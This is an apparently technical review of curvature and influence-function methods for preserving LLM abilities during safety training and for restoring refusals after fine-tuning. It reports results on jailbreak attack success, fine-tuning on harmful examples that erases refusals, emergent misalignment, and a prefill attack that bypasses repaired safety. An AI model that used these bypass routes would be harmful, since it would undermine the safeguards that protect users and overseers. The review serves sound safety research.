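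Using more reference data again had a drawback. When Niu and colleagues went from 500 to 2,000 samples, general abilities improved but safety got worse, because fewer directions remained for safety training. A curvature-based mask might ease this trade-off, since it would also allow changes to a layer's outputs that don't affect the model's predictions on general tasks. The methods of Ikram and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues could test this, but neither group tried theirs on safety training. Such a test would also need to check the optimiser, because Niu and colleagues prove their guarantee for plain gradient descent, and Adam would break it in the same way as it breaks CrispEdit's.

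### Projecting away from reference gradients

Other recent methods for safety training use the gradient of the reference loss instead of its curvature. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* computes one average gradient for each of several small datasets, covering abilities such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness. It then removes the part of every safety update that lies in the space these gradients span, which again protects general abilities.

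This approach protects far fewer directions than a curvature method, because each dataset contributes only one. It also works less well near a minimum of the reference loss, where the average gradient is close to zero and carries little information about which directions to protect. The gradients change as the model learns, so this approach recomputes them at regular intervals.

With supervised training followed by DPO, the average gain across the benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. That average combines tests of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from protecting general abilities.

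*SAVeR²* removes only the part of a safety gradient that conflicts with reasoning. To preserve as much of the gradient as possible, it chooses the reasoning examples that conflict least with the safety update. But this leaves out the examples on which safety training is most likely to damage reasoning.

*DNAlign* (2026) steers a model towards safe answers by adding control signals to its internal states instead of changing its weights. It projects those signals away from directions the model uses for neutral prompts. A developer can recover the original model by removing the signals, whereas undoing fine-tuning requires a copy of the old weights.

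### Freezing weights in rotated coordinates

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, protecting safety during later training. Its method, WSR-Tune, resembles CrispEdit but doesn't use curvature. WSR-Tune runs the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, finds the eigenvectors U of each layer's inputs, and rewrites the layer's weights as W̃ = WU. For each entry of W̃, it sums the absolute gradients of the safety loss. It then freezes the 10% of entries with the largest sums and trains the rest.

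WSR-Tune uses only the input half of K-FAC's rotation and leaves the outputs unrotated. Its importance score is close to a diagonal empirical Fisher, but it adds up absolute gradients instead of squared ones. The method therefore combines a rotation like CrispEdit's with a score for single entries like EWC's.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K and measured attack success over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around refusals:

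| Method | Attack success | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8 | 41.2 |
| Freezing important weights, no rotation | 9.2 | 40.4 |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9 | 39.0 |

Freezing the important weights accounted for most of the improvement in this test, and the choice of coordinates mattered much less. The rotation lowered attack success by a further 2.3 points but also lowered mathematics accuracy by 1.4 points. Freezing only 1% of the rotated entries gave an attack success rate of 6.8%, about as good as freezing 10%.

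## Influence estimates as a way to trace and repair side effects

Penalties and projection limit damage while a model trains. Influence functions help after training, when a developer has found a side effect and wants to know which examples caused it or to correct the model without retraining it. Tracing the examples and correcting the model both involve multiplying a gradient by inverse curvature.

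### Deriving the influence function

Suppose the weights θ* minimise a model's average training loss J over N examples. Give one example z, with loss ℓ(z, θ), a small extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the new minimum. The slope there is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. With H as the Hessian of J, this gives H(dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z, θ*) = 0, so

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*).

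Removing the example means setting ε to −1/N, which shifts the weights by about (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*). To predict the effect on a behaviour, choose a number m that measures it, such as the log-probability of refusing a harmless question, and take the dot product of its gradient with the shift:

change in m ≈ (1/N) ∇mᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*).

A negative result means the model would be less likely to refuse if it had trained without the example. After computing H⁻¹∇m once, a program needs only one gradient and one dot product to score each training example.

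Suppose the earlier model, whose two weights have curvatures of 100 and 0.01, has 1,000 training examples, and both gradients equal 1 for each weight. Removing the example moves the first weight by 0.00001 and the second by 0.1. The measure m changes by 0.10001, almost entirely because of the flat direction.

### Why errors in flat directions matter more

EWC multiplies by curvature, while an influence function divides by it. Suppose a program estimates the flat curvature as 0.02 instead of 0.01. For a move of 0.1, EWC's estimated rise in loss goes from 0.00005 to 0.0001, which hardly matters, but the influence estimate falls by half. Doubling the sharp curvature instead raises EWC's estimate from 0.5 to 1.0 but changes the influence estimate by only 0.000005.

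Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive a bound on this error. If κ is the true curvature in a direction, κ̂ the estimate and λ the damping, the error in the inverse is

1/(κ + λ) − 1/(κ̂ + λ).

For the flat weight, this is 50 without damping and 0.76 with λ = 0.1. But the same damping cuts the correct inverse from 100 to 9, so it stabilizes the estimate by removing most of the flat direction's contribution. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC is much more accurate than iterative methods for large models, but they assume that EK-FAC has already found the right directions, and it can get these wrong.

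*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) shows that flat directions matter in practice, since influence scores were clearly worse at predicting how retrained models behave when the calculation used only sharp directions. Stopping an iterative calculation early also implicitly adds damping of 1/(αJ), where α is the step size and J is the number of rounds. Even after 1,000 rounds with α = 0.01, the damping is 0.1, which is enough to remove 91% of the flat weight's influence in the example.

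### What influence functions predict

The derivation assumes that training reached a unique minimum, which rarely happens with neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts. Three arise because the two procedures answer different questions:

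- Retraining usually starts from the original random weights, while an influence function starts from the trained ones.
- Damping holds the weights near their current values.
- If the first training run stopped early, further training changes the model even when no example is missing.

The other two parts are calculation errors, one from treating the response as linear and one from inverting the curvature imprecisely. Across several small networks, the three differences in the question accounted for most of the disagreement.

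Bae and colleagues therefore propose a different standard, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For current weights θˢ, it finds the weights θ that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − εℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence that CrispEdit uses, measured on training example i. The formula describes how the current model would change if it had to do worse on example z while keeping its other predictions and its weights nearly the same. The first term's Hessian at θˢ equals the Gauss-Newton matrix G, so the damped influence formula is exact for an infinitesimal ε, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out. It is approximate when ε is large enough to represent removing an example.

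Bae and colleagues tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits, deleting one random training image at a time. The table shows the correlation between the estimated change in test loss and the change under each standard:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
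| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Later work has adopted this standard. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF instead of against retraining. Other researchers use influence for purposes that don't involve retraining. In *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026) generate code from a batch of prompts and estimate how far training on it would shift the weights. An unusual shift suggests that some of the prompts elicit insecure code. When a moderate to high share of the prompts was malicious, the best score was 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

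The PBRF is the right standard for repair, because the developer wants to change the current model slightly and keep everything else. It is less suitable for tracing, because a developer who finds bad examples will usually remove them and retrain. They would probably remove many at once, and Bae and colleagues found that the linear approximation got sharply worse as the number of removed examples grew.

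### Tests on language models

In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied the method to large language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models in earlier influence work had 300 million. To avoid computing a gradient for every training document, the paper first selected candidates that shared words with the query. Its EK-FAC estimates were competitive with those of much slower iterative methods. This result supports the calculation but doesn't establish that removing a highly ranked document would change the model as predicted.

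Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested a direct safety use, finding the fine-tuning examples that had destroyed a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on 20 harmful requests with compliant answers, mixed with harmless instructions. Attack success rose from 0.24% to 90.5% with the mixed data but only to 0.48% with harmless data alone, so the harmful examples had clearly caused the damage. The table shows how often each method gave its highest score to a harmful example:

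| Method | 20 harmful, 20 harmless | 20 harmful, 230 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, no curvature | 95.0% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA, an iterative inverse | 95.0% | 0.3% |
| DataInf, a formula for LoRA | 92.5% | 7.3% |
| Similarity of hidden states | 97.5% | 97.7% |

With 230 harmless examples, a random choice would be right 8% of the time, so all three gradient-based methods did worse than chance. Comparing hidden states, which is simpler and requires no gradients, nearly always ranked a harmful example first. It was worse at finding the rest. Only 51% of its top 20 examples were harmful, and only 16% in a repeat of the test on Mistral-7B.

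These results are strong evidence against using LiSSA or DataInf to clean a fine-tuning set, but Li and colleagues did not test K-FAC or EK-FAC. One of their explanations is that damping turns the inverse into a multiple of the identity matrix, so that curvature no longer affects the ranking. This is true only in flat directions, because damping barely changes the inverse in sharp ones. Still, LiSSA's results were almost the same as those of the plain dot product, so its curvature estimate evidently had little effect.

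They also argue that influence functions are flawed by definition, because changes in weights need not reflect changes in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the weights equally far, but only harmful fine-tuning destroyed refusals. However, an influence function uses the direction of a weight change as well as its length, and under the second-order estimate, changes of equal length can have very different effects.

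In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check that the examples they were looking for had mattered. They trained small GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without all the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test questions that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong. They then measured how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern or fact.

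The best influence method reached 86% for one grammatical pattern, the use of quantifiers after "there are", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the best result was 35% with one training corpus and 26% with the other. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and the method with no curvature correction was consistently the weakest, so curvature helped. However, an ordinary word-matching search found the reflexives perfectly.

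Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the question. With K-FAC and the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two relevant names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. A developer tracing a false refusal might similarly find examples that share its wording instead of the ones that taught the model to refuse. Scoring the difference between a right and a wrong answer helped a lot for two of the four patterns. For refusals, a developer could similarly compare each example's influence on refusing with its influence on answering helpfully.

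Sindlinger and colleagues used one random seed and studied pretraining, so their percentages may not carry over to fine-tuning large models. They also removed whole groups of sentences before retraining, rather than the highest-scoring sentences. *Concept Influence* (2026) comes closer to what a developer would do. It studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data such as bad medical advice makes a model misbehave more broadly. It ranks the fine-tuning examples by influence, removes those at one end of the ranking, and retrains the model to see whether traits such as sycophancy become weaker or stronger.

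Examples of the same kind differed in how much misalignment they caused. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found this. It concludes that influence methods can identify the worst examples, but that these differ from model to model. A developer therefore can't rely on a list compiled with another model. Both papers trace a loss of safety during later training, but neither traces a loss of general ability or new false refusals to safety examples.

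### Tracing through several stages of training

A model often learns a behaviour in one stage and loses it in another. The ordinary formula covers a single training objective, so it doesn't describe how an example from pretraining affects a model that has since gone through fine-tuning. Bao and colleagues extended it to two stages by treating fine-tuning as if it minimised

L_ft(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ_pt‖²,

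where L_ft is the fine-tuning loss, θ_pt the pretrained weights and α the strength of the pull towards them. If a different pretraining set had moved θ_pt slightly, the fine-tuned weights would have moved by α(H_ft + αI)⁻¹ times as much, where H_ft is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. Leaving out constant factors, which don't affect the ranking, a pretraining example's influence is

∇mᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ_pt),

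where H_pt is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. In directions where the fine-tuning loss is sharp, fine-tuning overwrites the example's effect. In flat directions the effect survives. The formula also has two inverses, so it can magnify errors in flat directions twice.

To support their assumption, Bao and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved two models and found that neither had moved more than 8% of the length of its pretrained weights. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't confirm it, because weights can be close to the pretrained ones without minimising the combined loss.

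The method was tested by searching for the sentences behind facts that BLOOMZ-560m, a small fine-tuned model, could be asked about. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or less, the two-stage formula found the right sentences more often than the one-stage formula, word matching or hidden-state similarity, though even the best results were far from perfect. With damping of 10⁻⁴, it lost most of its advantage over the one-stage formula and the plain gradient dot product.

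One of their examples shows how hard the scores can be to interpret. A 3-billion-weight model answered that fortune cookies came from China. The Wikipedia article with the highest estimated influence on this answer was relevant but contradicted it, describing similar cookies in nineteenth-century Japan and stating that they were not a Chinese tradition.

### Repairing a model with a small update

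The influence formula can also produce a correction. Suppose a developer wants to raise the loss on harmful answers, whose gradient is g, while keeping the estimated damage to reference data within a limit. Maximising gᵀd subject to dᵀHd ≤ δ² gives

d = δH⁻¹g / √(gᵀH⁻¹g),

where H is now the Hessian of the reference loss and δ sets the size of the step. The update moves mainly in directions that are flat for the reference data. To repair false refusals after safety training, a developer could instead use g to lower the loss on helpful answers to harmless questions, with general text and correct refusals as reference data.

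In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) use this kind of update to restore safety after later fine-tuning. They argue that fine-tuning barely changes the shape of the loss on harmful content, so a small update should be enough to bring refusals back.

Their method works as follows:

1. Take short steps on batches from the fine-tuning data and from a set of harmful requests, and record how each step changes the gradient.
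2. Use about ten of these records to approximate H⁻¹ with L-BFGS, a standard method that builds an inverse Hessian from past steps.
3. Compute the loss gradient on 50 other harmful examples and multiply it by the approximate inverse.
4. Rescale the result, add it to the LoRA weights, and shrink those weights slightly.
5. Repeat the whole procedure twice more.

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of three open models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions, and then tested each one. The table gives attack success on 382 harmful requests. SaLoRA is a competing method that adds a fixed safety module during fine-tuning.

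| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | SaLoRA | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The repair did little harm to other abilities on the benchmarks Bach and colleagues chose. Qwen's mathematics score recovered from 60.2 to 75.1, close to its original 76.4. They did not test false refusals. The restored safety was easy to bypass. When an attacker supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer, the repaired Llama-3.1 answered 63.0% of harmful requests, compared with 78.4% before the repair and 47.4% for the original model.

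The evidence that the loss keeps its shape is much weaker than these results. Bach and colleagues mainly compare the losses of individual examples before and after fine-tuning. On harmful content, the correlation was at least 0.99 with LoRA and between 0.85 and 0.99 with full fine-tuning, but it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86 on other kinds of text. An earlier version (Bach and colleagues, 2025) also reported correlations of 0.77 for Mistral and 0.80 for Gemma 2, which the final version leaves out.

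A correlation between examples doesn't measure how the loss changes with the weights. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful example by the same amount, the correlation would be 1 even though the model had become more likely to produce every one of those examples. Llama-3.1's correlation was 0.995 after the same kind of fine-tuning that raised its attack success to 25.5%.

The original Llama-2's average loss on harmful content was also oddly high, at 11.35. Guessing uniformly among its 32,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.4 per token. If the reported figure is also per token, the texts may have had a format unlike the model's training data, which alone could keep the ranking of examples stable.

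Bach and colleagues measure changes in the weights in one test. They moved Llama-3 8B's weights along two directions before and after fine-tuning and compared the curvature of the resulting loss surfaces. The surfaces differed by 1.5% for harmful content and 20.4% for general text, and by 12.8% and 72.0% in a second comparison with LoRA. These results support their claim more directly, but two directions and 32 examples are a very small sample of the loss surface.

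It is also unclear how much the repair depends on curvature. In Bach and colleagues' setup, rank-32 LoRA on Llama-2 7B trains about 17 million parameters, but ten records can describe curvature in at most ten directions. They also rescale each recorded step and gradient change to length 1, which discards the size of the curvature. For example, steps along directions with curvature 100 and 0.01 would both produce a record with curvature 1.

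Shrinking the LoRA weights may explain part of the success. Those weights contain everything that fine-tuning changed, so shrinking them moves the model back towards the original, safe version. Reducing both LoRA matrices by 10%, for example, removes 19% of the update. Many benchmark scores did move back towards their original values. A comparison with shrinking alone would show what the influence update adds, but Bach and colleagues don't report one.

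They compare their method with plain gradient ascent on harmful examples, which left Llama-3.1's attack success at 24.5%, but they describe that baseline without the shrinking step. The same table appears to mix results from different experiments, since the general-ability scores for their method are identical to those from a separate test with full fine-tuning. Their algorithm as written also has a minus sign that would lower the loss on harmful content instead of raising it, although the reported loss rose from 8.8 to 15.5. The original model's loss on harmful content was about 8.5, so the update did more than restore the old value.

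With full fine-tuning, attack success fell from 42.0% to 10.5% on Llama-3.1 and from 52.0% to 22.5% on Llama-2. These drops are harder to explain by shrinkage, because shrinking a model's full weights doesn't return the model to its original state.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* computes a corrective update with a fuller estimate of curvature. Its method, K-FADE, uses K-FAC to take a few steps that raise the loss on unwanted outputs. K-FADE changed the model's outputs on other data less than earlier unlearning methods did. If the unwanted behaviour returns after further training, a developer can reapply the saved update without recomputing it.

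## How accurate curvature estimates are for large language models

A curvature estimate can go wrong in three ways. A program may compute the wrong matrix, such as the empirical Fisher instead of the true Fisher. It may approximate the right matrix too coarsely by leaving out interactions between weights. It may also use too few examples. More reference data helps only with the last problem, so K-FAC's approximation errors remain no matter how much text a developer uses.

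Researchers can check a curvature approximation against the exact matrix only for small networks, because the exact matrix for a large language model is too big to store. For large models, they have measured parts of the curvature, such as its effect along chosen directions.

### Exact comparisons in small networks

Hong and colleagues computed the exact Hessian for networks with fewer than 10,000 weights, trained to classify tiny images of handwritten digits. They then simplified it one step at a time until they reached K-FAC. To measure the error, they multiplied training gradients by the approximate inverse and then by the exact Hessian, and checked how far the results were from the original gradients. They also scored the resulting influence estimates by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of training on random halves of the data. Measuring the actual effects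 took about 5,000 training runs per setting.

The table gives each step's share of the total error, then the total loss of quality, both in per cent. It covers a network of depth 8 after 10, 100 and 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 / 71.6 | 2.6 / 19.4 | 0.0 / 5.2 |
| Dropping interactions between layers | 6.7 / 13.1 | 12.6 / 26.3 | 8.3 / 47.0 |
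| To EK-FAC | 29.6 / −2.3 | 26.8 / 30.4 | 50.7 / 8.7 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60.2 / 17.6 | 58.1 / 24.0 | 41.0 / 39.2 |

The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC, which changes only the estimated size of the curvature in each direction, accounted for 41% to 60% of the error. But the steps that added the most error didn't always reduce quality the most. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for only 3.5% of the error but most of the lost quality. After 1,000 epochs, this step hardly mattered, and all the methods gave similar scores.

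A language model never comes close to predicting text perfectly, so in this respect it may resemble the network after 10 epochs more closely. That would make influence functions less reliable. It would matter less for penalties and projection, because the Gauss-Newton matrix is the right one for preserving a model's current outputs.

As depth increased from 1 to 8, the error rose and the quality score fell for every method, and the share of the error from dropping interactions between layers grew from 6.6% to 12.6%. K-FAC's directions also moved further from the true ones, which EK-FAC cannot correct. This trend is discouraging for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, but the tested networks had no attention and nobody knows whether the trend continues at that scale. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) notes that K-FAC is exact for linear networks with squared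 loss, but language models are not linear and don't use squared loss.

### Why projection can tolerate larger errors

Hong and colleagues tested influence functions, which divide by curvature. Projection uses curvature only to sort directions into sharp and flat ones, so it can tolerate much larger errors in the curvature estimates.

The small layer in the CrispEdit example had four directions, with curvatures of 50, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. Suppose an approximation gives 20, 0.9, 0.03 and 0.00001. The order is still right, and a 90% threshold blocks only the sharpest direction in both cases. But an undamped influence function would multiply by 100,000 in the flattest direction instead of 1,000. EWC needs more accurate estimates than the threshold but less accurate ones than the influence function. Its strength λ can offset an error that scales every weight's curvature by the same factor, but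 the ratios among the sharper weights must be roughly right.

Ikram and colleagues tested projection on LeNet-5, an image classifier with about 60,000 weights, which is small enough to compute the exact curvature. They trained the network to 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, then trained it on pictures of clothing. To protect its performance on digits, they blocked changes along the directions that were sharp for that task. They repeated this with thresholds from about 20% to 99.99999% and compared the trade-offs between the two tasks.

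The Gauss-Newton matrix did about as well as the exact Hessian, and K-FAC and EK-FAC came reasonably close to it. Using activations alone gave a worse trade-off. K-FAC's errors in size, which dominated in the digit networks of Hong and colleagues, evidently did little harm here. However, in this comparison Ikram and colleagues recomputed the blocked directions whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, which they did not do in their main language-model experiments.

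EWC also tolerated a poor estimate in the image experiments by van de Ven, where the aim was again to protect earlier image tasks. He split the CIFAR-10 dataset into five tasks with two classes each, trained a small ResNet on them in turn, and tuned λ for each way of computing the Fisher information. The table shows the average final accuracy over 30 runs, with standard errors:

| Fisher estimate | Accuracy |
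|---|---|
| Exact, all images | 84.9 ± 0.7 |
| Exact, 500 images | 84.6 ± 0.7 |
| One drawn label per image | 83.8 ± 0.7 |
| Batched shortcut | 83.4 ± 0.7 |
| Empirical Fisher | 83.3 ± 0.8 |
| No EWC | 69.5 ± 1.3 |

Van de Ven concludes that the exact Fisher is substantially better and advises using fewer examples rather than a cruder formula. The evidence for this is weak, because the exact Fisher beat the empirical one by only 1.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the runs were independent. Even the crudest estimate scored almost 14 points higher than training without EWC. On Split MNIST, the easier benchmark, the best λ differed by orders of magnitude across versions of EWC, but every version scored about 99%, so choosing λ well mattered far more than which formula was used.

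### Interactions between layers in language models

A program can multiply a language model's Hessian by a chosen direction v without storing the matrix. It computes the gradient at two nearby points and takes the difference:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε,

where ε is a small step size. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used such products to test whether it is safe to ignore interactions between layers, as K-FAC and EK-FAC do. They chose a random direction that changed every layer and computed each layer's part of Hv. They then repeated the calculation while changing only that layer. If layers did not interact, the two results would be identical, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1.

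Granziol and Juarev conclude that layer-by-layer approximations of curvature can fail catastrophically. For a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, the average relative error was 0.94 and the cosine similarity was 0.31. For a 1.3-billion-weight coding model that they had fine-tuned, the average relative error was 1.21 and the cosine similarity was 0.004.

The Qwen result shows that layers interact strongly with each other. If the layers' contributions are roughly independent, a cosine similarity of 0.31 means that a layer's own weights account for about 10% of the squared length of its part of Hv. The other 27 layers account for about 90%, or roughly 3% each. A layer therefore interacts more strongly with itself than with a typical other layer, but the other layers together contribute more.

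This test doesn't measure how badly K-FAC would misjudge the damage from fine-tuning. When v is a random move, the interactions between layers average out to zero in the estimated damage, ½vᵀHv. They matter when training moves many layers towards a common goal, which a random direction doesn't imitate. Granziol and Juarev also used the full Hessian, including the residual that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits. In networks with ReLU activations, that residual consists entirely of interactions between layers, so the test may overstate how much a layer-by-layer Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out.

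Numerical noise may explain part of the coding model's result. Granziol and Juarev estimate that Hessian products in 16-bit arithmetic have errors of about 0.01, and the average difference they measured for this model was only 0.0044. If they computed these products that way, rounding alone could have made the two results look unrelated.

Evidence from training, however, suggests that ignoring curvature between layers does limited harm. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (2025) trained language models with 150 million weights using either the full Gauss-Newton matrix or a separate one for each layer. The layer-by-layer version needed only 1.4 times as many steps as the full version to reach the same loss. But an optimiser measures curvature again at every step, so it can correct earlier mistakes, which a method that measures curvature once, before fine-tuning, cannot do.

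### K-FAC's scale within and between layers

K-FAC's curvature estimates can also be inaccurate within a layer. *LSVD* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on LLaVA-v1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images, which it aimed to compress using K-FAC. For each attention head's query weights, it divided the total curvature in the empirical Fisher by the total in K-FAC's approximation, so a ratio of 1 means that K-FAC has the right overall scale. Some heads had ratios close to 1, but others were above 2 and in several layers approached 3, so K-FAC underestimated their average curvature by up to a factor of almost three.

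This makes K-FAC's values unreliable for comparing layers or heads. Relative to other heads, a K-FAC penalty would protect some heads almost three times less than it should, and no single λ can correct that. CrispEdit avoids the problem by applying its threshold to each layer separately, so multiplying all of a layer's curvatures by the same number doesn't change which directions it blocks. But it also protects the same share of curvature in every layer, even if one layer matters much more to the reference loss.

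EK-FAC would correct the totals, because its measured curvatures add up to the Fisher's total for the layer. But the ratio doesn't show whether K-FAC has the right directions, or how well it performs in the multilayer perceptrons, which CrispEdit changes.

### Negative curvature in very large models

The Lanczos method can give a rough picture of a Hessian's eigenvalues. It repeatedly multiplies a random direction by the Hessian and returns a few representative eigenvalues, with an estimate of how many directions each stands for. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) applied it to a Llama model with 70 billion weights that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model. On Wikipedia text, the most negative eigenvalue was about −82,000 and the largest positive one about 21,000. Granziol and Juarev later found large negative eigenvalues in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights.

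Negative curvature in a direction means that the loss bends downwards, so a large enough move in that direction would reduce it. Granziol finds this strange in a trained model. A likely explanation is that the text used to measure the curvature differs from what the model last trained on. He tested this with Pythia-12B, whose training data, the Pile, are public. The negative eigenvalues disappeared as he used more text from the Pile, but remained on Wikipedia text. Granziol describes the Wikipedia text as data the model hadn't trained on, but the Pile includes English Wikipedia, so the explanation is uncertain.

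These results are a good reason not to use the exact Hessian to choose which directions to protect. A program that sorted its eigenvalues from largest to smallest would put the most negative ones last and treat those directions as the safest to change. Large moves along them might lower the reference loss while changing the model's answers a great deal. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this problem because it has no negative eigenvalues.

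The flat directions are harder to measure. Granziol used about ten products per run, which can yield only ten representative values. In the run on Wikipedia text, nine of these were large and together represented about 50 of the 70 billion directions. The tenth, 0.0145, represented all the others. In a run on news text, the corresponding value was 0.0000011. Multiplying these values by 70 billion gives the flat directions a total curvature of about a billion in the Wikipedia run, far more than that of all the sharp ones, and about 80,000 in the news run, roughly as much as one very sharp direction.

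Such a difference could disrupt projection even if the directions are ranked correctly. Overestimating billions of tiny values would make CrispEdit block many more directions, because its threshold is a share of the total curvature. Granziol suspects that 0.0145 came from an unlucky random start, but he did not repeat the run. He also left out a step that keeps the Lanczos directions perpendicular, because it requires storing all of them. Without that step, the method can count one eigenvalue twice, and the Wikipedia run contains two nearly equal values, −82,222 and −81,375. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) includes the step in its version of the method.

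### How many examples are enough

A shortage of examples seems to be the least serious of the three problems when the aim is to protect general abilities. CrispEdit preserved Llama-3-8B-Instruct's mathematics accuracy with curvature estimated from 100 samples, and EWC worked about as well with 500 images as with the full set. Granziol and Juarev measured Pythia-160M's curvature eigenvalues on about 1,000 examples from the Pile, and using 30 times as many made no meaningful difference.

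But similar eigenvalues don't guarantee similar directions, and a projection depends on the directions. The amount of data also mattered more in some of Granziol's earlier tests. For a 1.5-billion-weight model, the number of unusually large eigenvalues grew as he added news text. Estimating curvature probably takes more examples for rare behaviours than for general ones. It probably also takes more for confident refusals, because a small sample of drawn labels can miss most of their curvature.

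### Measuring one update directly

In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) define critical sharpness as 2 divided by the critical learning rate, which is the smallest step along an update that raises the loss above its starting value. To find this rate, they double or halve the step until the loss crosses its starting value, then narrow the range. This takes five or six runs of the model on a batch and no gradients beyond those of ordinary training.

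If the loss is quadratic along the update, critical sharpness equals the curvature divided by the initial downward slope. With a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 10, the loss falls, then returns to its starting value at a step of 0.02, which gives a critical sharpness of 100. The measured value closely followed this prediction throughout training in small image classifiers, while the measured and predicted values showed similar trends in GPT-style language models.

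Kalra and colleagues also use the measure to detect side effects, by checking whether an update computed from one loss raises another. They applied this to OLMo-2 7B to protect general ability during mathematics training. When the training mix was mostly mathematics, the pretraining loss was about ten times as sharp along the update as the losses on other tasks. The curves for the tasks crossed when about 70% of the mix was pretraining text, which suggested that this mix would allow the largest safe steps. When they trained the model on a billion tokens with various mixes and learning rates, the best balance between mathematics and MMLU came at about 60% pretraining text, close to the prediction.

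This is useful evidence that a curvature measurement can predict side effects in a 7-billion-weight model. But the measurement covers only one direction, so a developer can't use it to find safer directions. It also combines slope with curvature. If the reference loss is already at its minimum, even the smallest step raises it, so the critical learning rate is zero however flat the loss is. The developer would then have to choose a step size and measure the rise in loss directly.

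### When the loss is not quadratic

Even an exact Hessian could mislead a method that relies on flat directions. Singular learning theory studies models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same outputs. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) use it in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* to argue that the Hessian of such a model has no inverse, so the classical influence function is undefined. Damping makes the calculation possible, but the quadratic estimate still leaves out higher-order terms in the loss.

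The same objection applies to projection. Suppose the loss is (ab)² and the weights a and b are both zero. Every entry of the Hessian is zero, so a projection would allow any change. Moving either weight alone to 1 leaves the loss at zero, but moving both to 1 raises it to 1. The curvature at the starting point doesn't predict this rise, because the rise depends on the fourth power of the distance moved.

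Granziol and Juarev's measurements suggest that the quadratic region may be small along some directions. For Pythia-160M, a few large eigenvalues stood out clearly when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001, but not at 0.01, probably because the curvature changed over that distance. For comparison, a first Adam step with a learning rate of 0.00001 moves 160 million weights a total distance of about 0.13. The comparison isn't exact, because Adam moves in a different direction, and the results of Kalra and colleagues suggest that the quadratic estimate is more accurate along training updates.

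Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian altogether. Their method makes many small random changes to the trained weights while keeping them close to the original values and the training loss low. It records the loss on each training example, ℓᵢ, and a measure of the behaviour, m, then computes

influence = −Cov(ℓᵢ, m),

where Cov is the covariance over the sampled weights. If an example's loss and the measure rise and fall together, training harder on the example should lower both. For a well-behaved quadratic loss, the leading term is the ordinary influence function. The samples also capture the higher-order effects that the Hessian misses.

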